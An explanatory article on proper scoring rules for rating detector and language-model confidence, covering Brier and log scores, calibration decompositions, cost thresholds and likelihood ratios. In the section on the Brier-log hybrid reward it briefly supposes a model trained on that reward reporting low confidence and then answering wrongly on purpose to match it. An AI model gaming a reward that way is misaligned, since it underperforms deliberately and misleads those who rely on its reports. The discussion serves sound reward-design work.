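If a developer penalizes a detector only for its confidence on wrong verdicts, the best confidence to report is always 0.5. Rewarding confidence on right verdicts removes that incentive but can create an incentive to exaggerate. This happens under the simplest such rule, in which the reward and the penalty both increase linearly with confidence.

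### Why a linear penalty fails

Suppose a right verdict earns its confidence *c* and a wrong one costs *k* times *c*. If the true chance that the verdict is right is *q*, the expected reward is

$$q\,c - (1-q)\,k\,c = c\,\bigl[q - k(1-q)\bigr]$$

The bracket doesn't contain *c*, so the expected reward is linear in *c* and highest at one end of the range. The best report is 1 when the bracket is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. The switch happens at *q* = *k*/(1 + *k*), where every report has the same expected reward.

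With *k* = 1 the switching point is 0.5, so a detector scores best by reporting certainty on any verdict that is more likely right than wrong. For example, detector A's verdicts at 0.82 confidence are right 82% of the time. Reporting 0.82 for them scores 0.82 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.52 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.64.

A heavier penalty for errors only moves the switching point. At *k* = 9 that point is 0.9, so A would do best by reporting 1 for verdicts that are right 98% of the time and 0.5 for those that are right 82% of the time, which would raise its ECE from 0 to 0.17. At *k* = 19 the switching point is 0.95. No value of *k* makes 0.82 or 0.98 the best report.

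The same thing happens with more than two classes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that actually occurs. If she believes the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%, her expected payment is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims that sun is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point to a score proposed in 1999 for forecasts of continuous quantities that resembles the linear score and has the same flaw.

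### Proper and strictly proper rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could choose a forecast for its effect on their score instead of for the weather, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this, which statisticians call a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

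Let L(c, 1) be the loss for a right verdict with confidence *c*, and L(c, 0) the loss for a wrong one. The expected loss is

$$q\,L(c,1) + (1-q)\,L(c,0)$$

The rule is proper if, whatever the value of *q*, no report has a lower expected loss than *c* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. (Neyman uses "proper" for the strict version and "weakly proper" for the other, so it's worth checking which one a paper means.)

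A scoring rule that gives every verdict a penalty of zero is proper, because no report has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, but it is useless. The error rate has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, so it rewards choosing the likelier class but scores a confidence of 0.6 the same as one of 0.99. Only under a strictly proper rule does the true probability have a lower expected penalty than every other report.

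### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score charges (1 − *c*)² for a right verdict and *c*² for a wrong one. To find the best report, take the expected loss and differentiate it with respect to *c*:

$$\frac{d}{dc}\Bigl[q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2\Bigr] = -2q(1-c) + 2(1-q)c = 2(c-q)$$

The derivative is negative below *q*, zero at *q* and positive above it, so the expected loss has a single minimum at *c* = *q*. Multiplying out the expected loss gives *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². The first term remains even when *c* = *q*, and the second is the loss added by misreporting.

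The log score charges −ln *c* for a right verdict and −ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The same steps give

$$\frac{d}{dc}\Bigl[-q\ln c - (1-q)\ln(1-c)\Bigr] = -\frac{q}{c} + \frac{1-q}{1-c} = \frac{c-q}{c(1-c)}$$

This also changes sign only at *c* = *q*, so the log score is strictly proper too. The extra cost of misreporting is now

$$q\ln\frac{q}{c} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-c}$$

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

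With two classes, both scores are the same whether the record holds the confidence in the verdict or the probability of class 1. If a detector gives an honest statement a 0.04 probability of deception (class 1), its Brier score is 0.04² using that probability and (1 − 0.96)² using its confidence in the verdict, which are equal. The ECE can differ depending on which value is recorded.

Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for all classes, so with two classes it is twice the score used here and runs from 0 to 2. His example is a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Declaring rain impossible every time would have scored 0.60, even though that verdict would have been right seven times out of ten. Brier criticizes forecasters who use only zeros and ones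 without the skill to justify them.

### How to construct a proper rule

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description of them, in 1956, for forecasts with a finite number of outcomes. Savage introduced the form most people use now in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved it rigorously.

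Savage's construction is easiest to see on a graph of the expected loss of an honest report against the true chance *q*. For the Brier score, this curve is q(1 − q), an arch that is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The tangent to the arch at the reported confidence gives both penalties. Its height at *q* = 1 is the penalty for a right verdict, and its height at *q* = 0 is the penalty for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the arch is 0.09 high and its slope is −0.8, so the Brier penalty is 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01 for a right verdict and 0.09 + 0.72 = 0.81 for a wrong one.

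The tangent also gives the expected loss of a dishonest report. If the true chance is 0.8 and the detector reports 0.9, its expected loss is 0.17, the height at *q* = 0.8 of the tangent drawn at 0.9. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.16, the height of the arch at *q* = 0.8. Because the arch bends downwards everywhere, each tangent lies above it except where they touch, so misreporting always increases the expected loss. Any arch of this kind yields a strictly proper rule, and every strictly proper rule has one. Gneiting and Raftery, and also Neyman, work with rewards instead of losses, so their curves are the other way up. The error rate's arch has two straight sides meeting at *q* = 0.5. All reports on one side share a tangent, so reports of 0.6 and 0.99 have the same expected loss.

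It's easy to destroy propriety by accident. Neyman notes that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if you multiply the whole score by a positive number or add a constant. But suppose a developer who dislikes errors doubles the Brier charge for wrong verdicts and leaves the charge for right ones alone. The expected loss becomes q(1 − c)² + 2(1 − q)c², and setting its derivative to zero gives

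$$c = \frac{q}{q + 2(1-q)} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

With the extra penalty, a detector scores best on average by understating its confidence. It should report 0.82 for a verdict that is right 90% of the time and 0.96 for one that is right 98% of the time. To penalize confident errors more without this side effect, the developer also has to change the penalty for right verdicts, which means choosing a different arch.

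### What each rule charges for a confident error

The two scores differ most near certainty:

| Confidence | Brier, wrong verdict | Log, wrong verdict | Brier, right verdict | Log, right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The Brier penalty for an error can't exceed 1, so it barely rises once confidence passes 0.99. A calibrated detector is wrong a tenth as often at 0.999 confidence as at 0.99, but the Brier penalties for an error at those two levels differ by less than 2%. The log penalty has no upper limit and grows by 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) with each additional nine in the confidence.

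Because of this flattening, the Brier score barely penalizes exaggeration near certainty, although it remains proper. Suppose a detector reports 0.999 for verdicts that are right 99% of the time, so that errors are ten times as common as a user would expect. Compared with reporting 0.99, this makes its expected Brier score less than 1% worse and its expected log score 25% worse.

The altered version of A's record, with one error at 0.99999, has a CSR of 101 instead of 1, but its Brier score stays at 0.0836 to four decimal places and its log score rises only from 0.285 to 0.292. Even the log score changes far less than the CSR in response to a single extreme error, unless the confidence is exactly 1, in which case both are infinite. How heavily a rule should penalize confident errors depends on what people do with the detector's most confident verdicts.

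### Scoring detectors A and B

A and B differ only in that B makes more of its errors at 0.98. To get A's Brier score, add up the charges. Its 10 errors at 0.98 cost 0.9604 each and its 90 errors at 0.82 cost 0.6724 each, which makes 70.1. The 900 right verdicts add another 13.5, and dividing the total of 83.6 by 1,000 gives 0.0836. Here are both detectors, along with the equally accurate detector P, which reports 0.90 for everything:

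| Detector | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0836 | 0.285 |
| P | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.0964 | 0.380 |

A does better on both scores. B also ranks below P on both, because B's two levels of confidence suggest a difference between its verdicts that doesn't exist. B's log score is 33% higher than A's, while its Brier score is only 15% higher.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Let a_k be the share of right verdicts among the n_k verdicts with confidence c_k, and let *a* be the accuracy over all *n* verdicts. Then

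$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-c_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term, which Murphy called reliability, is like the ECE with squared gaps. Resolution reflects discrimination, because it is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, and it lowers the loss. Uncertainty is the score of a detector that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

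| Detector | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.09 | 0.0836 |
| B | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0964 |

A's accuracy at each confidence level differs from its overall accuracy by 0.08, so its resolution is 0.08² = 0.0064. Its confidences match its accuracy at each level. B's accuracy is 0.90 at both levels, so it has no resolution, and each of its confidences is off by 0.08. Half of the 0.0128 difference between the detectors therefore comes from B's miscalibration and half from its lack of discrimination.

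Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation, which scores the detector three times: with its original confidences, with each confidence replaced by the share of right verdicts at that confidence, and with every confidence replaced by the overall accuracy. For B, the three scores are 0.0964, 0.09 and 0.09. The calibration term is the first score minus the second, the resolution is the third minus the second, and the uncertainty is the third.

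The same recipe works for the log score, since no part of it depends on the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already shown that strictly proper scores can all be decomposed this way. With the log score, A has a resolution of 0.040, B has a calibration term of 0.055, and the uncertainty is 0.325 for both.

The two rules treat overconfidence differently in B's calibration term. The Brier score penalizes B's overconfident half, at 0.98, and its underconfident half, at 0.82, equally, by an average of 0.0064 per verdict. The log score's penalty is 0.084 per verdict for the overconfident half, more than three times the 0.025 for the underconfident half, although the gap is the same size.

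In real records, few verdicts share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to bin the confidences and use each bin's average, but then the three parts generally don't add up to the original score. Siegert's differences always do, but they depend on how one recalibrates the confidences for the second score. If every confidence is unique and each is replaced by the share of right verdicts at that value, the recalibrated confidences are all 0 or 1 and match the outcomes. The second score is then 0, and the decomposition counts the entire Brier score as miscalibration. Fitting a smooth curve, such as a logistic one, avoids this.

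### Choosing what to compare a score with

The payment detector from the earlier example has a Brier score of 0.0113, close to the perfect score of 0, even though most of its flags were wrong. The score is low mainly because only 1% of the payments were fraudulent, so almost any sensible forecast would score well.

The detector's score can be compared with Murphy's uncertainty term, which can be computed in two ways. If the outcome is whether the verdict was right, the term is 0.988 × 0.012 = 0.0119, the score of a reference that keeps the detector's verdicts but gives them all the same confidence. The detector appears slightly better than this reference. If the outcome is whether the payment was fraudulent, the term is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, the score of a reference that ignores the detector and reports a 1% chance of fraud for every payment. The detector is worse than this reference. Siegert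 argues that the reference should be whatever one would use if the forecasts weren't available, and for a bank deciding whether to use a detector at all, that is the second.

The detector does provide useful information. Its calibration term is 0.0054, and nearly all of that comes from the flags. If it reported a 45% chance of fraud for the payments it now flags and 0.1% for the others, its Brier score would be 0.0059, well below the reference.

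Meteorologists often express such a comparison as a skill score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for the reference. The payment detector's skill score is 1 − 0.0113/0.0099 = −0.14. Skill scores make results from different populations easier to interpret, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, Murphy showed that the benefit of hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem mostly affects small records.

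### Why a proper score needs a calibration measure beside it

A proper score rewards accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. A detector that is right 85% of the time and always reports 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. B scores better, with a lower Brier score of 0.0964, even though its verdicts at 0.98 are wrong five times as often as stated. That ranking is reasonable if the goal is the best overall forecasts, but wrong for a user who intends to act automatically on every verdict at 0.98 and needs that number to be true.

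If a detector's Brier score worsens from one month to the next, the detector may have become overconfident, or the cases may have become harder. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

Calibration measures have the opposite weakness, and Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrate it with a deliberately silly method. They took a popular image classifier and replaced all its confidences with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 images. They then tested it on 40,000 others and compared the result with temperature scaling. The classifier was right on 85.14% of the test images in all three versions:

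| Confidences | ECE | Brier score (summed over classes) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| One constant | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

Both proper scores show that the constant is a poor choice, although someone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would pick it. Isotonic regression, which produced very large CSRs in the tests on decision trees, had an infinite log score here because it gave some classes a probability of exactly zero.

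A two-class detector wouldn't show as large a jump in the log score. The images belong to 1,000 classes, and the constant method divides the remaining probability equally among the 999 classes it didn't choose, so each error has a log score of about 8.8. With two classes and the same accuracy, the constant method would have an overall log score of only 0.42. The ranking by ECE is still a serious problem, since Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE. They recommend always reporting a proper score alongside the calibration measure.

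In 1950, Brier saw the need for both a score and a comparison of forecasts with observed frequencies. He compared 85 forecasts with what happened and found that it had rained on no more than half the occasions when the stated chance was 0.80 or higher. The forecasters couldn't have learned from his score alone that they should lower their numbers. But he added that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies wouldn't be enough to show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often they come close to 0 or 1.

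The calibration measure is also worth keeping for a statistical reason. Proper scores average over every verdict, and most of their variation comes from which verdicts happen to be wrong. If A and B had each judged a different set of 1,000 cases, the gap between their Brier scores would be about 1.3 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The gap between their log scores would be about 2.8 standard errors. B's CSR, which tests calibration directly, was 10.9 standard deviations above 1.

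## How heavy the penalty should be

How heavily a score should penalize a confident error depends on what the error costs the person who acts on it. Suppose a user can act on a verdict, for example by blocking a payment, or leave it alone. Acting gains 1 if the verdict is right and costs *L* if it is wrong, and leaving it alone gains nothing. If the verdict is right with probability *q*, acting gains q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive when *q* is above L/(1 + L). Call this threshold *t*. Solving for the cost gives

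$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Acting only at confidences above 0.9 makes sense if a wrong action does 9 times as much harm as a right one does good. At a threshold of 0.99, the harm is 99 times the benefit. The table applies these penalties to detectors A and B, which each give 500 verdicts at 0.98 confidence and 500 at 0.82. A made 10 of its 100 errors at 0.98, and B made 50 at that level.

| User acts above | Cost of a wrong action | Total gain with A | Total gain with B |
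|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 300 | −500 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The detectors differ only for users whose confidence threshold is between 0.82 and 0.98. They are equally useful to someone who acts on every verdict, and neither is useful to someone who needs confidence above 0.98. A user who needs 95% certainty and believes B's confidences would do better to ignore B.

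### Telling the model what an error costs

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose grading language models with this penalty. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). They also give an equivalent version in which a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

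Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *t* = 0. An error then scores no lower than abstaining, so guessing is always worthwhile. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, and a model can't adjust to a penalty without being told what it is.

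They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated penalty, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.)

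Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the question stated what abstaining was worth. The experiment used default settings and was not designed to rank the models, but it directly tests for overconfidence without requiring a model to state a percentage.

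### Proper rules as mixtures of thresholds

Grading at a single threshold discards most of the information in a reported confidence. At *t* = 0.9, reports of 0.91 and 0.9999 always score the same, so the grade, though proper, is not strictly proper. A score that uses the whole scale has to combine many thresholds.

To do this, compare the detector's user with someone who acts on all the right verdicts and none of the wrong ones. At threshold *t*, the user loses 1 if a right verdict has a confidence below *t*, and t/(1 − t) if a wrong verdict has a confidence above it. Give each threshold a weight w(t), which sets how much decisions at that threshold count, and add up the losses:

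$$L(c,1) = \int_c^1 w(t)\,dt, \qquad L(c,0) = \int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Here L(c, 1) is the penalty for a right verdict and L(c, 0) is the penalty for a wrong one. In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, proper rules for two outcomes are mixtures of threshold decisions like these. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to turn the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues into rewards for training language models.

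The derivative of a rule's penalty for a right verdict is −w(c), which gives the rule's weights. The Brier penalty (1 − c)² has derivative −2(1 − c), so w(t) = 2(1 − t). With this weight, the second integral becomes the integral of 2t from 0 to c, which is c², the Brier penalty for an error. The log penalty −ln c has derivative −1/c, so w(t) = 1/t, and the second integral gives −ln(1 − c).

Tan and colleagues also study a rule that gives a reward of *c* for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The reward for a right answer rises at a constant rate of 1, so w(t) = 1. They call it the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the Brier reward at low confidence and the log reward near 1. The corresponding loss is 1 − c for a right verdict and −c − ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

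| Rule | Weight w(t) | Share of the weight between 0.5 and 1 that lies above 0.9 | Charge for an error at 0.99, relative to one at 0.5 | How much worse B scores than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2(1 − t) | 4% | 3.9 times | 15% |
| Log | 1/t | 15% | 6.6 times | 33% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 20% | 18.7 times | 45% |

These weights assume that a right action always gains 1. Some authors instead let a right action gain 1 − *t* and a wrong one lose *t*, so that the two amounts add up to 1, and they therefore describe the Brier score as weighting all thresholds equally. In those units the weights are 2 for Brier, 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) for log and 1/(1 − *t*) for the hybrid. The scores are identical under both conventions, but weights from two papers can be compared only if they use the same units.

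The weights also explain the difference between A and B. At any threshold t between 0.82 and 0.98, A's user gains 0.04/(1 − t) more per verdict than B's. Multiplying this by the Brier weight gives a constant 0.08, and multiplying that by the width of the range, 0.16, gives 0.0128, the difference between their Brier scores. Half of that difference comes from thresholds above 0.9, compared with 71% of the difference in log scores.

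Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing which decisions matter. A bank that blocks payments above 0.99 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.99 to a clerk has two thresholds, and it could put all the weight on them. The score would track the bank's losses closely, but a detector could report 0.75 or 0.98 for the same payment without changing the score. Ferrer's *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends such a score only when the use is well defined and won't change. Otherwise, a developer can put most of the weight near the thresholds in use and a little everywhere else. Tan and colleagues prove that when the weight is positive everywhere, the true probability is the only best report.

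### How steep a proper rule can be

The two integrals tie the penalty for wrong verdicts to the penalty for right ones. When a detector raises its confidence slightly from c, the penalty for a wrong verdict must rise c/(1 − c) times as much as the penalty for a right verdict falls. At 0.99 that ratio is 99. Doubling the Brier penalty only for wrong verdicts breaks this relation and so leads detectors to understate their confidence.

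A proper rule can still penalize confident errors much more heavily than the log score does. In one example, the penalty at confidence c is √((1 − c)/c) for a right verdict and √(c/(1 − c)) for a wrong one. A wrong verdict's penalty is then 3 at 0.9, 9.9 at 0.99 and 31.6 at 0.999, compared with 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 under the log score.

The calibrated size ratio counts an error made with confidence c as 1/(1 − c) verdicts, which is steeper still. A proper rule can penalize errors that heavily only if it also rewards right verdicts by ln(c/(1 − c)), which grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. If a proper rule's penalty for a right verdict has a lower limit, as it does in the Brier and log scores, the rule must penalize errors made with near certainty less heavily than the calibrated size ratio does.

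Steep rules also penalize overstatement more than understatement. Suppose a verdict is right 90% of the time, and the detector reports either 0.95 or 0.85:

| Rule | Expected loss added by reporting 0.95 | Expected loss added by reporting 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Log | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Hybrid | 0.019 | 0.009 |

Tan and colleagues say that the hybrid has an "underconfidence bias". A detector still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly, but if it can't estimate its chance of being right exactly, it loses less by guessing too low than too high. They designed the hybrid as a training reward, and training adds the risk that a model will report low confidence and then answer wrongly on purpose to match it.

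### When false alarms and misses cost different amounts

The calculation so far gives a wrong flag and a wrong clearance at the same confidence the same cost, which is rarely realistic. Let *p* be the probability that a case belongs to the class the detector looks for. If correct decisions cost nothing, Ferrer shows that the cheapest policy is to flag a case when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

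A school that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed machine-written essay should flag an essay only when *p* is above 0.95. If missing a fraud costs a bank 20 times as much as stopping a harmless payment, the bank should flag a payment when *p* is above 1/21, or about 0.05. Most of the payments just above that threshold are legitimate. The bank needs *p* for this rule, rather than the confidence in the verdict.

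The expected cost is the average cost of the decisions a detector makes. The payment detector from the earlier example raised 110 false alarms and missed 10 of the 100 frauds among 10,000 payments. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss 20, its errors cost 110 + 200 = 310 in total. Flagging nothing would cost 2,000 and flagging everything 9,900. Ferrer divides the detector's total by the cost of the least costly policy that ignores the detector, here flagging nothing, which gives 310/2,000 = 0.155. A value above 1 means the user would be better off without the detector.

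If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the same detector scores 120/100 = 1.2, which agrees with its negative skill score. It becomes worth using once a miss is more than about 1.22 times as harmful as a false alarm. We therefore can't judge whether this detector is any good without knowing how harmful each kind of error is.

Common measures imply penalties that their users may never have considered. Accuracy penalizes both kinds of error equally. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, weights each error in inverse proportion to how common its true class is, so with 1% fraud, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. Ferrer argues for stating the penalties openly and notes that few fields outside speech processing do so as standard practice.

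The bank may not know its costs exactly. If it thinks a miss costs between 10 and 50 times as much as a false alarm, its threshold for *p* lies between 1/51 and 1/11, or 0.02 and 0.09. It can put the threshold weight on that range to get a proper score for the decisions it might make. The Brier and log scores treat the two classes symmetrically, so neither gives this range more weight than the corresponding one near *p* = 1.

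### Likelihood ratios and the forensic cost

A probability of fraud or deception depends on the base rate, which may be different where the detector is used. A likelihood ratio (LR) avoids this. It is the probability of the evidence if the case belongs to the class the detector looks for, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it doesn't. For a base rate π, Ferrer's rule becomes

$$\mathrm{LR} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

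An essay detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.95/0.05 = 19 for every flag. If a school considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a miss, and half the essays are machine-written, the LR required to act on a flag is also 19, so acting is no better or worse than not acting. If only 1% are machine-written, the required LR is 1,881, and the school shouldn't act on any flag from this detector alone.

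Speaker-verification systems often report LRs because their developers don't know the base rate in advance. Forensic speaker comparison also has a legal reason to use LRs, because the expert assesses how strongly two recordings support the claim that the same person is speaking, while the court decides how plausible that claim was before it heard the recordings.

The usual score for such systems is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006:

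$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac12\Bigl[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same}}\,\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{LR}}\Bigr) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different}}\,\log_2(1+\mathrm{LR})\Bigr]$$

The first mean is over pairs of recordings from the same speaker, and the second is over pairs from different speakers. This is the log score with base-2 logarithms and a base rate fixed at 50%, because at that base rate an LR corresponds to a probability of LR/(1 + LR). A system that always reports an LR of 1, and so provides no evidence, scores 1.

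The measure can be applied to the essay detector by replacing same and different speakers with machine-written and human essays. The detector then scores 0.29, whatever the base rate. If it exaggerates by reporting LRs of 1,000 for flags and 1/1,000 for clearances, its score rises to 0.50. With LRs of 1,000,000 and 1/1,000,000, the score is 0.997, so exaggeration has made a detector that is right 95% of the time about as useful as no evidence at all. Exaggeration could not do this under a bounded score, because the penalty per error would stop growing.

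### The case against very steep penalties

An unbounded penalty lets one verdict decide a comparison. In single precision, a confidence within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens when a detector's raw score is above about 17. If one of A's 100 errors had such a confidence, A's log score would be infinite, and A would rank below B because of a rounding error.

Ferrer considers the heavy penalty an advantage where extreme errors could have extreme consequences. A system that even rarely gives a patient with a malignant tumour a probability of 0.0 of having one should probably not be in use. This is a good argument if the patient really has the tumour, but a mistake in the record may also cause the extreme penalty.

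Suppose a detector gives every verdict a confidence of 0.9999 and is always right, but 1% of the labels are wrong. Each wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error, with a penalty of 9.21, and together these penalties raise the mean log score from 0.0001 to about 0.092. A detector with the same verdicts and a confidence of 0.99 would score 0.056 and look clearly better, although its confidence is further from its true accuracy of 100%. The two detectors' Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.0100 and 0.0099.

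In a sense the log score is correct here, because the verdicts match the recorded labels only 99% of the time. If the rate of wrong labels *e* is known and is the same for all cases, one remedy is to score the probability that the verdict matches the label, which is c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e. With *e* = 0.01 this probability can't exceed 0.99, so the penalty for an error can't exceed 4.61. But the rate is rarely the same for all cases, because human annotators make more mistakes on difficult ones.

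Rechecking the labels of confident errors also helps. Among 10,000 verdicts with a calibrated confidence of 0.9999, about 1 should be wrong, while a 1% rate of wrong labels produces about 100 apparent errors, few enough for a reviewer to check by hand. But checking only the cases where verdict and label disagree favours the detector, because it misses wrong labels that match wrong verdicts. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

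The most common remedy is clipping, which treats every confidence above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 0.99, the log score's penalty for an error is at most 4.61. Clipping keeps the threshold weight w(t) = 1/t up to the cap and sets it to zero above. The score remains proper, but it no longer distinguishes between reports above the cap, so a detector can report 0.9999 for verdicts that are right 99% of the time without extra penalty.

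The cap should be higher than any confidence threshold at which someone acts. A bank that transfers money automatically at 0.99999 can't use a cap of 0.99, but a school that never acts on confidence alone loses little by using one. A small record can't support a very high cap, though, because 1,000 verdicts are too few to reliably distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999.

The economist Reinhard Selten raised a more fundamental objection in 1998, arguing that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between very small probabilities and gives an infinite expected loss for calling a very unlikely event impossible. He also wanted a score to be neutral, meaning that reporting *c* when the truth is *q* should add the same expected loss as reporting *q* when the truth is *c*. The Brier score is neutral because the added loss is (c − q)² in both cases. The log score is not, since reporting 0.999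 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.37, while reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.999 adds only 0.10.

Neutrality seems a reasonable requirement for comparing two scientific theories without favouring either in advance. It is less convincing for a detector whose users act on high confidence. Overstated confidence leads them to take actions that lose money on average, which can be much worse than missing the gains they pass up when confidence is understated. If a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 99, the threshold for acting is 0.99. Acting on a verdict that is right 90% of the time then loses 9 on average (0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9), while not acting on one that is right 99.9% of the time forgoes only 0.9 (0.999 − 0.001 × 99). The Brier score treats the two mistakes more evenly because it gives little weight to thresholds that high. Selten's objection is strongest when nobody makes decisions at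 such thresholds.

### A flat surcharge on every error

*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) proposes a different penalty, which adds the same amount to the score of every wrong verdict, whatever its confidence. It addresses a problem that arises with three or more classes. Suppose the second of three classes is the true one. A forecast of (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) gives the right verdict, and (0.51, 0.49, 0) gives a wrong one. Summed over the classes, their Brier scores are 0.653 and 0.520, so the wrong verdict has the better (lower) score. It also has the better log score, because it gives the true class a higher probability.

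Ahmadian and colleagues call a score "superior" if every right verdict scores better than every wrong one. To achieve this with *K* classes, they add (K − 1)/K to the Brier score of each wrong verdict, or ln *K* to its log score.

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, shows that much smaller surcharges are enough. The worst Brier score a right verdict can have is (K − 1)/K, when the forecast is almost evenly spread over all the classes. The best score a wrong verdict can have is 1/2, when the true class and one other class have almost equal probabilities and the rest have none. The surcharge only has to cover the difference:

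$$\frac{K-1}{K} - \frac12 = \frac{K-2}{2K}$$

With three classes, this surcharge is 1/6, a quarter of the published 2/3. With ten classes, it is 0.4 instead of 0.9. The corresponding surcharge for the log score is ln(K/2). If a fixed rule breaks ties, the surcharge must be very slightly above these values.

For two classes the formula gives zero. The true class has a probability of at least 0.5 when the verdict is right and at most 0.5 when it is wrong. Since both scores improve as that probability rises, they already rank right verdicts above wrong ones, except in a tie. Two-class detectors such as A and B therefore don't need the surcharge.

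The score remains proper with the extra penalty for wrong verdicts, but the original proof contains a mistake. It assumes that an honest forecaster never incurs this penalty, although the class that an honest forecaster rates most likely is sometimes wrong. Ahmadian's corrected proof uses the fact that the error rate is a proper score, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper one. The corrected proof requires every forecast to give a single verdict, even when classes are tied for most likely.

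The original software instead counts a tie as correct if the true class is among those tied. A forecaster can then avoid the surcharge by giving every class the same probability. If the true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this scores better than an honest report when the surcharge exceeds 0.093. Trained networks rarely output exact ties, so the defect probably didn't affect published results.

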